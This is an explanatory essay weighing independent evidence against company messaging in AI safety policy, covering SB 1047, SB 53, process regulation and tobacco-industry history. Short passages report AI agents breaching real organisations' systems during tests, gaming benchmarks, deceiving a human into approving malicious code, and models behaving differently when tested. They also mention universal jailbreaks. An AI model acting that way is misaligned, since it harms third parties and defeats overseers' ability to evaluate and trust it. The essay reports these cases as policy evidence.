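# Should scientific evidence or company messaging drive AI safety policy?

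## What is the dispute about?

AI safety policy is the set of laws, standards and voluntary agreements that governments use to try to limit the harm AI may cause. Most of the current argument concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the companies that develop them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. To write sensible rules, governments need to know what these models can do, how they fail and whether their safeguards work. The developers have much of that knowledge, and they also stand to gain or lose a great deal of money depending on the rules.

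Some people want AI safety policy to rest on scientific evidence that outsiders can check, and want officials to treat a company's statements as claims that still need testing. Others reply that nobody understands AI systems as well as the people who build them. Policymakers also face a problem of timing called the evidence dilemma. Acting early may produce needless or ineffective rules, while waiting for proof may leave society exposed.

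One example is a White House accord of September 2026 on "super intelligence", the term the US government now uses for AI. The heads of several developers signed it, including Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. According to Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026), the accord is voluntary. Each company is to run an internal monitoring team, hire independent outside assessors and set up a committee of its own board to receive the audit reports. The Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) that the administration has not explained how it will check that companies do this.

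### Why regulators depend on developers

Information asymmetry means that a regulated company knows much more about its product than the regulator does. Every regulator of a technical industry faces some of it. With frontier models, the first problem is access to the product. To learn what a model could do in the wrong hands, a tester needs a version with weakened safeguards, because the public version may refuse the test requests. Only the developer can supply such a version of an unreleased model. Developers frequently do, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), but under voluntary agreements. Developers' own test results are also hard to obtain. Policymakers have limited access to information about how companies test and monitor emerging risks, and about how well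 different safeguards work, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the science.

*The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026), an article in the magazine Tech Policy Press, gives figures for two other parts of the imbalance, computing power and people. It says that private owners hold nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power and that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. Both figures have a basis, but neither means quite what it seems to.

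The 80% figure comes from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), which compiled public data on about 500 AI supercomputers. It found that companies' share of the sample's combined performance rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. The researchers estimate that the sample covers only 10–20% of world capacity. They think the overall split is broadly representative, and they may well be right, but company announcements were among their main sources, so the figure depends partly on what companies chose to announce.

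A newer estimate by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing trends, counts chips instead of supercomputers. It estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. But owning chips does not mean training frontier models on them. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic rely on other companies' chips, and most AI computing power probably does not go to frontier AI. The figures support only the more modest claim that universities and governments own a small part of the hardware.

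That matters to a regulator because testing uses hardware too. *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (Willison, 2026), citing the writer Drew Breunig, reports that when Britain's AI Security Institute tested one of Anthropic's models for its skill at cyberattacks, the results kept improving as the testers spent more on computation. An outside tester on a small budget could therefore underestimate a model's abilities without making any mistake.

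The PhD figure is about right, but only for the United States and Canada in 2020 and 2021. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), industry's share peaked at 77% in 2022 and fell to 65% by 2024, or to 63% if the total includes graduates who were self-employed, out of work or doing something else. Industry took 280 new AI PhDs in 2022 and 288 in 2024, while the number going into academia rose from 79 to 145. Stanford HAI concludes that this challenges the idea of a "brain drain" from universities. However, the survey counts new graduates, and a regulator would care more about where experienced people work.

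Hiring those people can also cause problems. In April 2026 the US government's testing centre hired Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, as its director. Burns moved across the country and gave up Anthropic equity to take the job, but was out of the job after four days. White House officials were uneasy about the Anthropic connection while the administration was in dispute with the company, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

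### Who takes part

Developers train the models, test them and decide what to publish about the tests. Third-party evaluators are outside organisations that test a developer's models or examine its safety practices. One is METR, a non-profit that gets access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release. Hatheway points out that METR receives computing credits from the labs it works with, which raises a question about its independence.

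Two government bodies that test AI models come up often in this dispute. The UK AI Security Institute, a research organisation within the British science ministry, tests frontier models before release but does not approve or ban them, according to Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours*. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does similar work with a focus on national security, and had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. The US government has since renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The British institute has about £66 million a year and the American centre $10 million, according to Mint's *AI oversight*. ABC News reported that by November 2026 the American centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

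The British institute also relies on voluntary agreements, so its funding gives it no right to access companies' models. In autumn 2026 the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US had reviewed them. Testing of the latest models resumed in October. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", The Indian Express reported in *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

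Academics study AI models and also argue about how policy should use those studies. *Advancing Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2025), by twenty academics in *Science*, makes the case for evidence-based AI policy and warns that evidence is far from certain to inform policy in practice. Campaign groups press governments. Americans for Responsible Innovation, for instance, tracks what happens to the US testing centre, as in MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

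### Four terms

In this dispute, evidence means findings that people other than their producer can examine. One example is the UK AI Security Institute's work on universal jailbreaks, which are general methods of getting round a model's safety rules. The time its testers needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Secret findings fit this definition poorly, even when they are accurate. A US executive order of 2026 sets up a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that this leaves no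 outsiders able to catch errors, and asks for "verifiable evidence" in place of "institutional faith".

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, for example, the AI Security Institute gave an Anthropic model hacking puzzles and multi-step simulated attacks. A system card is a report that a developer writes and publishes with a model, describing its tests and safeguards. OpenAI published one with GPT-4 in 2023.

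A corporate narrative is an account of a technology's risks, benefits or proper regulation that a company promotes and that serves its interests, whether or not it is true. For example, Zuckerberg said that the September accord would assure the public that the technology would work as intended. That may turn out to be correct, but it also suits a company that would rather audit itself than answer to a regulator. Boine argues in *How Narratives Are Shaping AI Law and Policy* that such stories, from companies or anyone else, affect which policies seem reasonable. Boine's main example is the idea of an AI cold war between the United States and China, which made export controls look natural and cooperation on safety look naive. A national commission led by Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, took up that idea in its 2021 report to Congress.

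### Why science and companies are not clean opposites

Companies produce a good deal of the scientific evidence as well as the messaging, and some of that evidence embarrasses them. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its cybersecurity evaluations and disclosed three cases in which its models had reached the internet and broken into the systems of real organisations. OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had exploited weaknesses in their test environment and fetched the answers to a benchmark from another company's platform. That August, the UK institute reported that an agent in its own tests had invented online identities to get a human to approve malicious code, according to The Indian Express. A policymaker who ignored all company evidence would have missed the Anthropic and OpenAI findings.

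A company's claim about its own model can be self-interested and still be true. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but held it back from general release because, it said, the model was too good at finding security flaws. Sceptics could see that the company stood to gain from owning a model too powerful to sell. The law firm Stephenson Harwood observes in *That Mythos moment* that the UK institute did not try to judge Anthropic's motives. The institute had run cyber tests on AI models since 2023, so it could compare Mythos with earlier models on equal terms, and it found a significant improvement on multi-step attacks. Willison reads the result as support for Anthropic's claims, though it supports only the claim about capability. According to The Decoder, the institute also thought that other models of comparable skill were probably not far behind, which makes Mythos look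 less exceptional.

Independent researchers also have interests. They need access, computing power and grants, and Hatheway notes that reliance on corporate partners for computing shapes which questions academics ask. Hatheway's remedy, a network of independent testing institutes with stable funding, would bring money and jobs to the researchers who staffed them. That is no reason to reject the proposal, but a company's proposal ought not to be rejected just because it suits the company, either. Governments are not neutral either. The body that tests American models also has a duty to defend American companies abroad, since NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page lists guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies" by other countries as one of the center's tasks.

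### Questions of fact and questions of value

How likely a given harm is and how bad it would be are questions of fact, even where nobody can yet answer them well. How much risk is acceptable, who should bear it, and for what benefit are questions of value.

Suppose two officials agree that releasing a model would raise the yearly chance of a serious attack on a hospital network from 1% to 2%. One favours release because the model would speed up medical research. The other thinks no company has the right to impose that extra risk on patients who never agreed to it. Better testing could change the 2% estimate, and someone could try to measure the benefit to research, but the officials might accept every result and still disagree about whether to release the model.

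The jailbreak finding leaves the same gap. Safeguards that hold for several hours are much better than ones that hold for several minutes, yet every system the UK institute had tested could still be bypassed in some way. Whether several hours is long enough depends on what the safeguard protects and how much danger the public will accept. The institute's report makes no policy recommendations, which seems the right division of labour because voters can remove ministers, but not scientists, for accepting too much risk.

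Values also guide what people measure, so the division is not entirely clear-cut. The American centre concentrates on what it calls "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Hatheway wants independent testers to look at data privacy and the integrity of information as well. Experiments can't settle which of these should get more funding, and a harm is unlikely to seem demonstrable if nobody measures it.

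### Two suspicions about companies

Many critics suspect that developers play down risks to avoid rules, so they discount companies' assurances. A rule can delay a product or force a company to publish something awkward, which gives companies a motive to be reassuring. Hatheway argues that self-regulation fails when commercial incentives and public safety diverge. Critics who spoke to the Associated Press feared that the US centre's findings could be softened in deference to the industry.

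Others suspect the opposite, that developers play up risks to obtain rules that hurt their rivals. If a law required $10 million of safety testing for each model, a company with revenue of $10 billion would spend a thousandth of it to test one model, while a start-up with revenue of $10 million would spend all of it. A large developer that frightened legislators into passing such a law would gain protection from smaller rivals, and the public would lose the benefits of competition. This would be regulatory capture, a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence. Anyone who shares this suspicion will discount a company's warnings. They will not be reassured that AI executives were themselves calling for regulation in September 2026, as Mint reported, or that OpenAI has urged policymakers to give the US testing centre more money.

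Some scholars make a related charge that is not about rules. They hold that companies like OpenAI only pretend to be building artificial general intelligence, a system as competent as humans at every task, to create hype and inflate their value. Boine answers that OpenAI's founders set up the company to build such a system and that most of its early staff sincerely believed in that goal. This is a decent reply to the accusation of pretence, but it does less to show that the belief was correct, and sincere people can profit from what they believe.

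Both suspicions can be true of the same company, which might warn about AI in general while reassuring people about its own product. But if someone treats every reassurance as concealment and every warning as a sales pitch, nothing a developer says can count in its favour, whatever the facts are. A company's motive gives officials a reason to check its statements. The British testers checked Anthropic's statement about Mythos without first having to settle whether the company meant it.

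## How much evidence should policymakers have before they regulate AI?

The amount of evidence policymakers need should depend on what the rule would do. Banning the release of a class of models could do society a lot of harm if the danger turned out to be imaginary, so a ban needs strong evidence. A duty to report accidents does much less harm if it proves unnecessary, and it gives officials evidence they can use later. Most people in this dispute would accept this. They disagree about how far to trust the existing evidence and what governments should do while they wait for more.

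### The fight over SB 1047

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to test these models for the ability to cause catastrophic harm, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon or shut down a power grid, and to take reasonable steps against any danger they found.

Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the science committee of the US House of Representatives, thought the bill lacked a sound basis. In a letter to its author, State Senator Scott Wiener, on the website of the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), Lofgren wrote that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties or weapons from advanced models, but ample evidence of discrimination and misinformation, which the bill largely ignored. Lofgren also thought testing was not advanced enough to support the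 bill's requirements, because nobody had yet written standard tests that developers could use to determine with confidence whether a model might cause such harm. Lofgren added that the bill tied legal liability to guidance that did not exist.

Wiener (2024), in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, answered that OpenAI and Anthropic had both named chemical, biological and nuclear weapons as a potential threat from their models. The largest developers had already promised, to the White House and at a summit in Seoul, to do much of what the bill would require. On testing, Wiener could point only to a draft from NIST, and argued that legislators who wait for completely clear standards will never pass anything. A developer's warning is some evidence of danger but does not supply a reliable test, so Wiener answers the first complaint better than the second.

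AI researchers also disagreed about the bill. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the field's most eminent scientists, joined Lawrence Lessig and Stuart Russell in calling it the "bare minimum" for effective regulation in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024). That September, seventeen other academics took a more cautious position in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024). They wrote that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence of risk should meet "a high evidentiary standard". They defined neither phrase, so readers could take "highly committal" to mean either SB 1047 or a ban on releasing models.

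Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill five days later. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that California could regulate alone if necessary, but that its approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". He also expressed the opposite worry, that the state "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". His main objection was that the bill selected models by their cost and computing power, regardless of where people used them, although a small specialised model might be just as dangerous. In a press release from the California State Senate, Wiener rejected the suggestion that the bill lacked empirical support.

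Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, drew the most restrictive conclusion, arguing in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (Casado, 2024) that governments should depart from existing rules only once they understand the marginal risks of AI. He cited the academics in support, but left out that they had also called for more transparency, suggested a registry of capable models and wanted an early-warning system "as soon as possible". According to Brice (2024), in *A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation*, Casado told a conference that a venture capitalist "clearly" has a bias and should not drive the conversation, but had driven it on SB 1047.

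More evidence would not have satisfied every opponent of SB 1047. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) objected that the bill regulated the development of models instead of their misuse. That objection rests largely on a value judgment about who should be responsible for harm.

### What counts as evidence?

All seventeen academics later wrote the *Science* article of July 2025 with three others. They point out that standards of evidence differ between fields. In health policy, evidence generally means randomised trials or observational data. Economists also accept theory, such as the models behind macroeconomic forecasts. People who argue about AI have no such shared standard, so two of them can agree that policy should follow the evidence but disagree about what counts as evidence.

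The three newcomers had all worked on *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), a study that Newsom commissioned after the veto. Because the science of testing AI is immature, the report accepts historical comparisons, simulations and adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) as evidence, in addition to observed harms. The researchers argue that people can predict that a nuclear weapon would cause extensive harm without watching one explode.

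The nuclear comparison gives predictions about AI a bit too much credit. Physicists could make that prediction because they had a well-tested theory of what happens inside a bomb. Nobody has a comparable theory of what will happen if a terrorist uses a language model, and Bommasani and colleagues themselves call current testing methods "nascent and ad hoc". A prediction can be evidence, but its weight depends on the theory or track record behind it.

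They also sort AI's risks by how much evidence supports them. Scams, fake intimate images, biased output and breaches of privacy already cause documented harm. The evidence for AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of human control over AI systems was partial but growing. Some experts thought these dangers were decades away, while others thought they could cause societal-scale harm within months.

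That evidence has grown since Lofgren's letter. By June 2025 an OpenAI model had outperformed 94% of expert virologists in one comparison, according to Bommasani and colleagues. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that by early 2026 AI companies' security analyses indicated that criminals and government-linked groups were using AI in real cyberattacks. Mass casualties from AI are still only a forecast, so Lofgren's sentence remains true in its narrowest sense, but it was a weaker reason to wait in 2026 than in 2024.

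### Marginal risk

The academics want researchers to focus on marginal risk, the risk that AI adds beyond that of existing tools such as search engines. Suppose that 2% of people who try to make a certain poison succeed with a search engine and 3% succeed with a chatbot, so the marginal risk is one percentage point. A perfect safeguard on the chatbot would remove only that point, while checks by the shops that sell the ingredients might reduce the full 3%. This is why the *Science* article recommends stronger defences outside AI, such as controls on suppliers of biological materials and better protection for ordinary software.

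Casado uses "marginal risk" differently, to mean a new class of risk that calls for a fundamental change in policy. If chatbots doubled the amount of fraud, the academics would count that as a large marginal risk, but under Casado's definition there might be none, because fraud is not new and is already illegal. A legislator who hears that experts want rules based on marginal risk should find out which definition they mean.

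Estimates of marginal risk also depend on the baseline. If officials compare each model only with the one before it, every release may seem to add little risk even as the total keeps rising. Bommasani and colleagues avoid this in the California report by comparing AI with the technologies society was used to before it. Even then, nobody can measure the marginal risk of a model that does not exist yet, so a government that insisted on knowing it before acting would usually be regulating the previous generation.

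### Why the existing evidence may mislead

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, call evidence indispensable but warn against demanding a lot of it before passing any rule. They first argue that the existing evidence is biased, so a government that relies on it will neglect some harms.

Some of the bias in the evidence comes from what companies publish. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users, and Microsoft fixed the problem without publishing a report on what had gone wrong. Other harms are hard to measure. Researchers can spot a model that insults an ethnic group more easily than one that makes subtler associations about it. Researchers also tend to study what they know. Western work on fairness concentrates on race and gender, for instance, and may miss discrimination by caste in India.

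Disasters without precedent leave no evidence until they happen. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded on the tenth, and Casper and colleagues say this record led engineers to neglect warnings. But a shuttle with a 10% chance of exploding on each flight would still survive nine flights in a row about 39% of the time (0.9⁹). Engineers can therefore learn very little from nine safe flights about whether the risk is 10% or nearly zero. Likewise, policymakers can learn very little about the risk of a catastrophe from a handful of AI models that have not yet caused one.

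This part of the argument is persuasive but one-sided, because nearly all the biases on the list hide harm, while other biases could exaggerate it. A researcher may find it easier to publish a frightening result than a dull one, and a company may gain from alarm about its own model, as Anthropic could with Mythos. The biases give officials a reason to seek better evidence, but not to assume that AI is more harmful than the evidence suggests.

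Casper and colleagues also object to industry's role in research. They complain that five of the 2024 statement's seventeen authors had undisclosed ties to for-profit companies. The five included a vice president of AI research at Meta and co-founders of companies such as World Labs and Databricks. In October 2024 the academics added a note that several of them had unlisted affiliations, but it did not name the companies. The *Science* article discloses more, listing company ties for eight of its twenty authors, including Fei-Fei Li at World Labs and Ion Stoica at Databricks. It lists none for two of the five named by Casper and colleagues, though those two may have left their posts by then.

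The complaint is fair, because readers of a political statement should know which of its authors might lose money from the rules it discusses. But undisclosed ties do not show that the advice was bad. Fortune (2024) reported that when Newsom proposed that Li lead the work on new guardrails, Li had publicly opposed SB 1047 and founded a start-up that had raised $230 million. Yet the report Li later co-led favoured public disclosure, whistleblower protection and incident reporting, and California soon wrote all three into law. A sceptic could reply that these duties are milder than the ones Li had opposed.

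### Rules that limit and rules that inform

Casper and colleagues then distinguish between two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, while process regulation governs how developers work, for instance by requiring them to test, document and report. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, and requiring nutrition facts on the packet is process regulation.

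They accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive regulation, though not always a decisive one. But they think it is a reason to adopt process regulation, because these rules produce the missing understanding. Waiting for evidence before asking companies to provide it could delay regulation for a long time.

This distinction weakens Newsom's objection to thresholds. Cost and computing power are poor measures of danger, and a ban based on them would cover some harmless models. But if a threshold only determines who must register a model, a mistake means a company does unnecessary paperwork. SB 1047 included both kinds of rule. Its testing duty was a process rule, but its duty to take reasonable steps against dangers could have limited what a developer released.

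Casper and colleagues propose fifteen objectives, all of them process rules. The table groups them by purpose and shows them alongside SB 53, a later California law.

| Purpose | The fifteen objectives | In SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise in government | A public institute that studies AI risks | No |
| Knowing what exists | Registration of frontier models; basic information about each model; records of computing power | A public report with each new frontier model |
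| Examining risks in advance | Internal risk assessments; independent risk assessments; plans to reduce risks; records of security measures; records of shutdown procedures | Published safety frameworks; assessments of catastrophic risk |
| Learning from use | Monitoring reports after release; incident reports; labels on AI-generated content | Incident reports |
| Making the records count | Access to documents; comparison of developers' documents in court; whistleblower protection | Access to some documents; whistleblower protection |

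In February 2025, Casper and colleagues checked which of these measures seven governments had adopted. The European Union had adopted nine in full and five in part. It lacked only the measure allowing courts to compare one developer's documents with another's, which none of the seven had adopted. The United States had adopted only one measure, a testing institute.

California changed that with SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. It took effect in January 2026 and was the first American law on the safety of frontier models, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Developers must publish a safety framework, post a report before releasing a new frontier model, send the state's emergency office their assessments of catastrophic risk, and report critical safety incidents (Mayer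 Brown, *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). The law also protects whistleblowers.

SB 53 therefore meets four of the fifteen objectives (internal assessments, risk plans, incident reports and whistleblower protection) and parts of two others. Even this count is generous, because Casper and colleagues wanted duties that apply whatever the risk, while much of SB 53 concerns catastrophes. According to the California State Assembly, an earlier draft would have required developers to pass yearly outside audits from 2030, but the final law does not include this requirement.

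Newsom's demand for science seems to have been more than an excuse for the veto. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported that he then asked for a "science-based trajectory analysis" of frontier models. That request led to the California report. Several of the report's principles, including those on transparency and incident reporting, reappear almost word for word in the opening findings of the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025). The veto delayed legislation by a year, and the law that followed requires disclosure instead of setting limits.

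### Do process rules cost little?

Casper and colleagues believe that most of these duties would be a light burden. They note that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already committed to the heavier ones, such as risk assessments. But they give no cost figures, and "process regulation" covers both filling in a registration form and paying outsiders to examine a model for weeks.

Reporting requirements create legal risks for companies as well as paperwork. Lawyers advise companies not to write down dangers, because an opponent can later show the document to a jury. Casper and colleagues hope that if developers must record risks, and courts and the public can read the records, developers will have a reason to manage the risks better. This could well work, but it relies on exposing companies to lawsuits and criticism, which they are unlikely to consider a minor burden. Different states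 may also require different reports. Dawn Song, a lead author of the 2024 statement, counted about 600 AI proposals in 45 states within a year, according to Brice. Governments must also pay people to read the reports they collect.

Casper and colleagues' claim that these measures cost little is believable for registration, incident reports and whistleblower protection. The claim needs supporting figures for independent assessments, and they do not provide any.

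An example shows how much a regulation's cost matters. Suppose a technology has a 10% chance of causing 1,000 units of harm. A ban would cost 120 units and prevent the harm, while a reporting requirement would cost 5 and reveal whether the danger is real.

Doing nothing costs 100 on average, because there is a 10% chance of losing 1,000. Banning the technology now costs 120, so a government with only these two options should do nothing. But it can also ask for the report first and ban the technology only if the danger is real. That costs 17 on average, which is 5 for the report plus 10% of the 120 for a ban.

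The low figure depends on the report arriving in time. If the harm occurs before the report in half of the dangerous cases, the chances of suffering the harm and of needing the ban are 5% each. Reporting first then costs 5 + 0.05 × 1,000 + 0.05 × 120 = 61. The next table repeats the calculation for higher chances of danger.

| Average cost of each policy | 10% chance of danger | 20% chance | 30% chance |
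|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| Ban now | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Report first, always in time | 17 | 29 | 41 |
| Report first, too late in half the dangerous cases | 61 | 117 | 173 |

In the first column, requiring the report is better than doing nothing unless its cost rises from 5 to more than 88. Casper and colleagues could therefore be badly wrong about costs and still be right to want the report. Timing matters more than cost. With a 30% chance of danger and a report that often comes too late, an immediate ban is clearly better than waiting. A report that misses half of the real dangers is as costly as one that comes too late half the time, so poor tests weaken the case for reporting first just as delay does.

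The example also suggests how people who disagree about the danger might agree on a rule. A reliable and timely report is better than doing nothing whenever the chance of danger is above about 0.6%, so someone who puts the chance at 1% and someone who puts it at 30% should both want the report. But the calculation assumes that the government acts on what it learns, and averages are a poor guide when the harm would be irreversible.

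### How policy can produce evidence

By 2025 the academics' position had moved closer to Casper and colleagues'. The *Science* article does not include the demand for a "high evidentiary standard". Citing Casper and colleagues, the academics warn that people have used calls for evidence to justify inaction, as the tobacco industry did. They propose several ways for governments to respond to the evidence dilemma by getting evidence faster.

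Developers and outsiders should test models before release. The testers should publish the test conditions, such as how long they had, whether the developer paid them and whether they were free to report bad results. Without those details, a reader cannot tell whether a model passed a hard test or an easy one.

Tests before release reveal little about what happens once millions of people use a model, so the academics also want more disclosure and monitoring. They want large developers to tell the public, not only governments, how they manage risks, because journalists and independent researchers often find harms first. In a 2024 index that scored 14 companies on transparency, the major developers were least open about how people used their models after release. The academics recommend a system for reporting harms, like the one for cyberattacks on American infrastructure. The system would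 first need rules on what counts as an incident and who must report it.

Outside researchers need legal protection too. A researcher who jailbreaks a model to test it usually breaks the developer's terms of service, and risks losing access or being sued. The academics want a "safe harbor", which would legally protect researchers who act in good faith and disclose problems responsibly. This seems to be one of the least burdensome proposals, since companies would mainly have to refrain from punishing people who test their products.

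### Deciding the response in advance

Evidence does not lead to action by itself, because people can spend years arguing about whether a finding is serious enough, or change the standard once they see the finding. The academics therefore recommend if-then rules, which set the response before anyone knows what the evidence will show. Governments already use such rules in fiscal and disaster policy. Two officials who disagree about when AI will be able to help an amateur build a biological weapon might still agree on what should happen if it can.

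The 2024 statement contained an early version, a "blueprint" that would match possible conditions to policy responses. The publication *Transformer* pointed out that this closely resembled the safety policies developers were already writing for themselves. It described three ways to enforce such commitments. Companies could make them voluntarily, governments could require companies to write their own and keep to them, or governments could write the commitments themselves. SB 1047 took the second approach. *Transformer* also favoured it, arguing that companies under competitive pressure break voluntary promises and that officials do not yet know enough to write the details.

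Anthropic's policy shows how much depends on the wording of a rule's condition. In early 2025 the company's rules called for stronger safeguards once a model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Bommasani and colleagues report in the California study that the company added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 that May because it could not rule out that the model needed them. The same uncertain test result could trigger safeguards under a rule that applies when danger cannot be ruled out, but not under one that requires proof of danger.

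If-then rules also fail when the test misses the danger. Bengio and colleagues warn that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. The rule would then not take effect, and officials might take that as a sign that the model is safe. Under a sensible rule, other evidence, such as incident reports, could also trigger the response.

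### Who can certify and combine the evidence?

Few officials can read thousands of technical papers and judge which ones to believe. In medicine, experts use a system called GRADE to rate the quality of evidence. AI has no established equivalent, but two international bodies have taken on part of the job.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is the second edition of a review that governments requested at a summit at Bletchley Park in 2023. Yoshua Bengio chairs it and leads a writing team of more than 30 people. An advisory panel, with one member from each of 29 countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), gives technical feedback only. Eighteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, also sent reviewers. The writers had full discretion over the text, including which reviewers' comments to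 accept.

The report makes no policy recommendations, which matters because its chair had campaigned for SB 1047. Its writers include both Rishi Bommasani and Stephen Casper, so neither side of the argument about evidence controls it. According to the academics in *Science*, the experts for the first edition judged sources by originality, impact and openness about methods, and did not rely on peer review alone. That suits a field where important results often appear outside journals, though it leaves a lot to the writers' judgment.

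The International AI Safety Report has limits as a guide for governments. Britain commissioned it and provides part of its secretariat through the AI Security Institute, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. The United States, home of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, did not nominate a panel member, although many of the report's writers work there. The 2026 edition covers only risks that arise at the frontier of AI's abilities, and drops the first edition's treatment of bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. A yearly review also dates quickly. The 2026 edition appeared in February, months before Anthropic disclosed break-ins by its models.

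The other body is the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in August 2025. The Secretary-General proposes its 40 members and the Assembly appoints them, with no more than two from any one country. They serve in a personal capacity. The panel's reports, like Bengio's, are meant to inform policy without prescribing it. The panel has a wider mandate from the world's governments, but those governments also vote on its members. Bengio's writers are further from such politics and answer to fewer countries.

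Neither body can make a developer hand over its results. Both combine what others have published, so if developers publish mainly flattering findings, even a careful review will be lopsided. California's incident reports could help correct this, but the legislature exempted them from the state's public records law, so outside researchers may see little of them.

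## What happened when other industries supplied the evidence about their own products?

Cigarette makers, oil companies, drug companies and aircraft manufacturers have all supplied evidence about their own products, with results that range from decades of fraud to a system that works tolerably well. Historians mostly study the failures because companies that were honest with their regulators are less interesting to write about, so these cases show how company evidence can go wrong but can't be used to estimate how often it does.

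### Tobacco

In 1953 the presidents of five American cigarette companies met to plan a response to public worry about smoking, and they hired a public relations firm. They agreed that no company would compete by suggesting its cigarettes were less risky than another's, according to the D.C. Circuit's *USA v. Council for Tobacco Research, et al* (2009), a federal appeals ruling against the industry. The following January they ran "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" as a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers. According to a transcript titled *Jan. 4, 1954*, the companies declared that there was "no proof" that smoking caused lung cancer and that they believed their products were "not injurious to health". They also promised to pay for research, with advice from scientists who had no stake in the industry.

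Some executives may have believed this at the time. Edwin Jacobs, an industry lawyer, said that many officials in 1953 expected the charge against cigarettes to prove false. But that same year Claude Teague, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, reviewed the published studies and concluded that they tended to confirm a link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. The companies grew surer of the danger as they did more research, yet for more than forty years they told the public that the question was open. The D.C. Circuit largely upheld a finding that they had committed fraud.

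Independent scientists found that smoking causes cancer without needing the tobacco companies' files. In 1957 a study group with members from the American Cancer Society and the National Cancer Institute called smoking a cause of the rise in one type of lung cancer "beyond a reasonable doubt", according to *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer*. In 1959 a group of leading epidemiologists accepted that there was more to learn, but rejected the idea that scientists must wait for all the evidence before judging it.

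By the early 1970s, the tobacco companies knew that people who switched to low-tar cigarettes took in as much tar as before, because they took more puffs, inhaled more deeply or covered the ventilation holes with their fingers. Evidence at the trial suggested that for some time the companies understood this better than regulators did, while selling these brands to smokers worried about their health.

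Tobacco companies also paid for a great deal of science. By 1986 their Council for Tobacco Research had provided more than $130 million in support, resulting in nearly 2,600 papers. Abdalla and Abdalla (2020), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, which compares the tobacco industry's funding of academics with that of technology companies, accept that much of this research was good. Most of it had nothing to do with the effects of smoking on health. The people who chose the projects, usually lawyers, rejected proposals that acknowledged that nicotine was addictive and sought out research on other possible causes of lung cancer, such as keeping pet birds. Even when the studies were honest, the industry deceived people through its choice of which studies to fund and how it used them. In 1990, for instance, jurors in a Mississippi trial saw a list of the universities and medical schools that the council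 had supported. The historian Brandt (2012), in *Inventing Conflicts of Interest*, argues that the industry created a scientific controversy by giving academics a financial interest in it.

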